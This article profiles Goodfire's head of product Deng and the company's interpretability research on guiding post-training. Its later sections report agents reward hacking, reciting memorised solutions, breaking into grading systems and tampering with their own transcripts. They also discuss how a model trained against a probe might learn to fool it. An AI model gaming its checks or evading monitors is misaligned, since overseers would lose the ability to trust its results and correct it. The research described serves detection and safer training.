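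Deng asked for design partners that customise language models or work on the frontier of coding and reasoning models. Deng also wanted partners in what Goodfire calls "pixel space", which covers video, robotics and world models. World models generate or predict an environment that behaves consistently. Deng said they didn't feel equipped to define the term more exactly.

They were interested because people can see the concept in an image or video, so researchers get feedback much faster than with a language model, where someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually with another model's help. Deng said that an image demo Bissell had built was probably what first made the team think the technology could change the world.

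Deng also speculated about a product that could help developers detect harmful actors in scenes generated by a world model, but did not describe an experiment. Labelling all that footage by hand isn't feasible, but SAE features might help generate synthetic examples that could then train a probe. As in the Rakuten project, the weak point is that a probe trained on generated scenes still has to work on different ones.

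### Series B, Silico and OpenAI

Goodfire announced its Series B on the day of the Latent Space recording. The investment firm B Capital led the round, which raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. AI Engineer says the money supports research, tools for designing models, and more partnerships in AI agents and life sciences.

By the summer Goodfire had a product much like the repeatable platform in Deng's job description. Silico is an AI agent that does interpretability research on a customer's own models. The user sets a research goal, and Silico plans experiments, runs them across many computers, monitors their progress and returns results the user can inspect. It can use probes, SAEs and methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. It automates far more of the work than Ember did. Goodfire's website has offered versions of Silico for language models, life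 sciences, and robotics and vision, which closely match the fields where Deng and Bissell had sought partners in February. Deng presumably contributed to Silico as head of product, but the public accounts of it don't describe her role.

Goodfire has also used its methods on other organisations' models. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in an Ai2 model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Outsiders can do such work on Ai2's models because it publishes its whole post-training process, whereas closed labs would have to give them access.

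On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from within, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers are to use the company's platform to examine model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

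Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project but thought it looked a lot like contract work. The terms support that reading. Apollo has promised two public reports, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is useful for safety and also close to the work Goodfire does for any other customer.

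The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the Series B valuation (Seyfferth, 2026, *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. According to Mowshowitz's account of the reporting, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

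OpenAI's description of the project names no Goodfire staff, so it doesn't show whether Deng helped arrange it or whether they were still head of product. The latest dated evidence for the title is the February interview. The Org also lists the title, but its profile is undated.

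## Deng's public views on training, scale and safety

Deng's fullest public argument is about post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. Deng made the argument in a few minutes of conversation on Latent Space in February 2026, and searches found no other interviews or talks by Deng. Goodfire researchers have since published experiments that test much of the argument, but Deng is not an author of any of the three main studies.

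### The case for guiding training

Deng starts with the side effects of post-training. Some models become sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Others learn reward hacking, getting a high score in training without properly doing the task. Deng called these extreme examples and said that businesses run into more ordinary problems, such as a customised model picking up noise from the data or failing to learn its task.

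Deng also thinks that a model's internals hold information about such problems. They gave the example of hallucination, where a model states something false as fact. They said Goodfire had seen that models have some internal awareness of uncertainty, or some sort of user-pleasing behaviour that leads to hallucinations. Deng wants developers to use this information "to actually guide the learning process", instead of training a model and then finding out what went wrong.

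Wang asked whether working with Goodfire would have prevented the 2025 controversy over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become overly flattering. Wang had just called the idea a pitch when Deng answered, "I think so," without giving evidence.

When Wang asked whether skills like legal reasoning would simply emerge with scale, Deng said scale helps because more data carries more information and averages out noise. But a larger data set also contains more lessons nobody wants the model to learn. Deng said Goodfire was not "anti-scale", but called the current cycle of training, deployment and evaluation "deeply broken".

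Deng imagined using human feedback to turn a model into an expert legal reasoner almost in real time. They admitted that this would need new learning algorithms and that it was unclear what the product would be. They did see demand, since many companies want to fine-tune open models but struggle to get the behaviour they want without experts in model training.

This is a change of emphasis from the 2024 seed announcement, in which Deng had presented interpretability as a way to avoid retraining.

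Deng said Goodfire was concentrating on post-training but saw no reason why the techniques wouldn't work earlier in training. In a February 2026 Goodfire essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gave one reason to expect less from them before post-training. Most of a model's internal structure has formed by the time post-training begins, so the tools have more to work with at that stage.

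### Unintended lessons in preference data

Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, provides the best evidence for Deng's complaint about post-training. It was trained partly on Dolci, a data set that pairs a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. According to Ai2, Goodfire found that training on Dolci improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred reply encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

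In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe how to look for such lessons before training. They represent the replies with SAE features and test statistically which features distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones. This gives a list of concepts that the model might learn to produce more or less often.

Nobody has to think of the behaviour in advance. One cluster of Dolci prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, and training made Olmo more willing to write it. The example is silly, but it supports Deng's point better than the harmful requests do, because developers already test for those and would be unlikely to test for this.

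### What activations reveal

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internals carry usable information about hallucinations. The team used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, checked the claims in Gemma's answers with web search, and the team trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

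In one experiment, Gemma generated 256 possible repairs for each hallucination. The team chose the best repair either with probes or by prompting Gemma to rate its own repairs from 1 to 10. The probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations therefore held information that was missing from its answers, as Llama's had at Rakuten. This fits Deng's remark about internal awareness, though it doesn't show whether hallucinations come from uncertainty or a tendency to please.

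In September 2026 Goodfire reported a similar signal for reward hacking. The team ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The rates are so high partly because the count includes runs where a model recited a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently, as well as runs where it broke into a grading system.

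To find the signal, the researchers used simple synthetic code examples and took the difference between two average activations:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{hack}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}.$$

If the averages were $(5, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, the direction would be $(4, 0)$, and only the first number would matter. A direction found this way might reflect some quirk of the examples, so the team looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage described processors that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than suspicious code.

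Goodfire says its probes also catch cases that a language model misses when monitoring the agent's written reasoning. That matters because some agents have tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

### From detection to training

Detecting a problem is easier than training it away. Prasad and colleagues attempted the second with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. Their system works as follows:

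1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A further probe estimates the probability $p$ that the response properly dealt with the error. It reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. The original model also scores the response for legibility, $\ell$, and for staying on topic, $s$.

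The reward is the product of the three scores:

$$r = p \cdot \ell \cdot s.$$

A response with $p = 0.9$ gets no reward if its legibility is zero, so the model can't increase its reward by producing gibberish that happens to get a high probe score.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure includes writing 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to pick one. It has three parts:

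| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less without any help | 10 |
| Repairs placed in the answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Repairs dealt with the errors they addressed | 13 |

The 58% reduction overstates how much the model learned. With the monitor switched off, only 10 points of the trained model's reduction remain. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitor and with repairs placed in its answers, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so perhaps half of the total needed no training. Deng's claim is about guiding learning, and the 10 points are the most direct evidence for it.

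The monitor caught only 56 of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model still produced. Of those 56, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24.

Still, the gain doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims. Without repairs in the text, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its score moved by a point or less on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while the team estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. However, Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so any consistent mistake in its judgements would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

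Bhalla and colleagues worked on preference training instead. In theory, such training multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Suppose two replies are equally likely and equally accurate, but the second flatters the user and gets a reward of 1.5 instead of 1. With $\beta = 1$, training makes the flattering reply $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely as the other. One remedy is to subtract a score for the unwanted concept:

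$$r' = r - \lambda s_u.$$

If the flattery scores are 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, both replies get a reward of 1, so flattery no longer increases the reward.

The team compared this remedy with three others: filtering the data, steering the model during training, and adding a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model doesn't learn it as a default. For the test, they altered 5% of the training data to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. The remedies substantially reduced these traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits. The test was favourable because the researchers had planted the traits and knew what to look for.

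McGrath, writing for Goodfire, acknowledges that the company's current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours. Legal reasoning is much harder, so Deng's caution about it still looks right.

### Training on the signal that monitors the model

The main objection to this programme is that using probes in training may make them unreliable. If developers only read a model's internals, training does not reward the model for making those internals look good. Once a probe's output becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to score well on the probe while behaving as badly as before, and developers could no longer rely on the probe to detect the problem. Deng did not discuss this objection on Latent Space.

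McGrath's essay addresses this objection and concedes that naive versions fail in exactly this way. He replies that the reward probe reads the frozen copy's activations, which the model in training can alter only by writing different text. He reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues say the safeguard worked in this case but might fail with further optimisation.

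McGrath also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before deployment can be slow and thorough. But if all the tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, a model could get past both sets. He calls such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a later episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he and Balsam agreed that paranoia is a way of life in alignment research.

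*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested SAE features as a reward for Octo-Base, a robot-control model, in simulation. The features were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing the actions with the highest feature reward raised that reward considerably but did not make the robot succeed more often. The model was not trained further, so it had no chance to learn to fool the features. The problem was that the features were a poor guide to success, which using a frozen copy of the model would not have fixed. Goodfire's hallucination probes are probably less prone to this problem because they were trained on verdicts about the outcome itself.

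### Judging interpretability by its uses

Deng's argument is also an answer to a wider complaint that interpretability research has explained a lot but had little practical effect. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, attribute the problem more to weak evaluation standards than to a lack of methods. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

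They propose judging interpretability work by the decisions it enables outside the field. A study does well if it specifies an action precisely and tests whether the action helps, ideally against ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They don't want to apply this standard to everything, and they defend exploratory research.

The hallucination study meets this standard fairly well because it makes a specific change to training and measures the result. The work on Dolci does too, because it identifies which examples a developer should examine. The work on reward-hacking probes is less advanced. Goodfire proposes pausing runs when a probe detects cheating and fixing the tasks that encourage it, but in September it was still studying how much these steps would reduce cheating.

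All three studies used open models. Orgad and colleagues list this dependence as a barrier because the most concerning models are often closed. Goodfire's assessment work inside OpenAI could get around this barrier.

### Safety and oversight

Wang asked Deng whether Goodfire took part in the arguments between people who want to stop AI development and people who want to make it safer. Deng said that many of the team had spent time in Berkeley, a centre of AI safety research, and admired researchers there. Deng described their own view as "very grounded", saying that developers should be able to build models that do what people want and should have scalable oversight, meaning supervision methods that keep working as models become more capable. Deng considers these the key to many of the technical problems of alignment.

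They added that Goodfire would do safety research to check that its techniques work on concrete problems such as reward hacking. They also want humans to "play a big role" in deploying future superintelligent agents. Deng did not say which decisions humans should keep, or what should happen if oversight falls behind.

They also did not say how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether governments should regulate AI, or whether companies should slow down, though Wang's question was broad enough to cover all three. Deng may have strong opinions on these topics and may have preferred not to share them in an interview about the company's work.

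Goodfire's own statements about safety are stronger. On its *About Us* page, the company says that AI has the potential for "devastating harm" and describes its aim as a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence. The December 2024 launch post for Ember, which lists Deng in its byline, invited researchers to use the product for alignment work and described safety as "at the core of everything we do". Goodfire published a fuller statement of its approach to safety the same day, which its blog index credits to McGrath alone.
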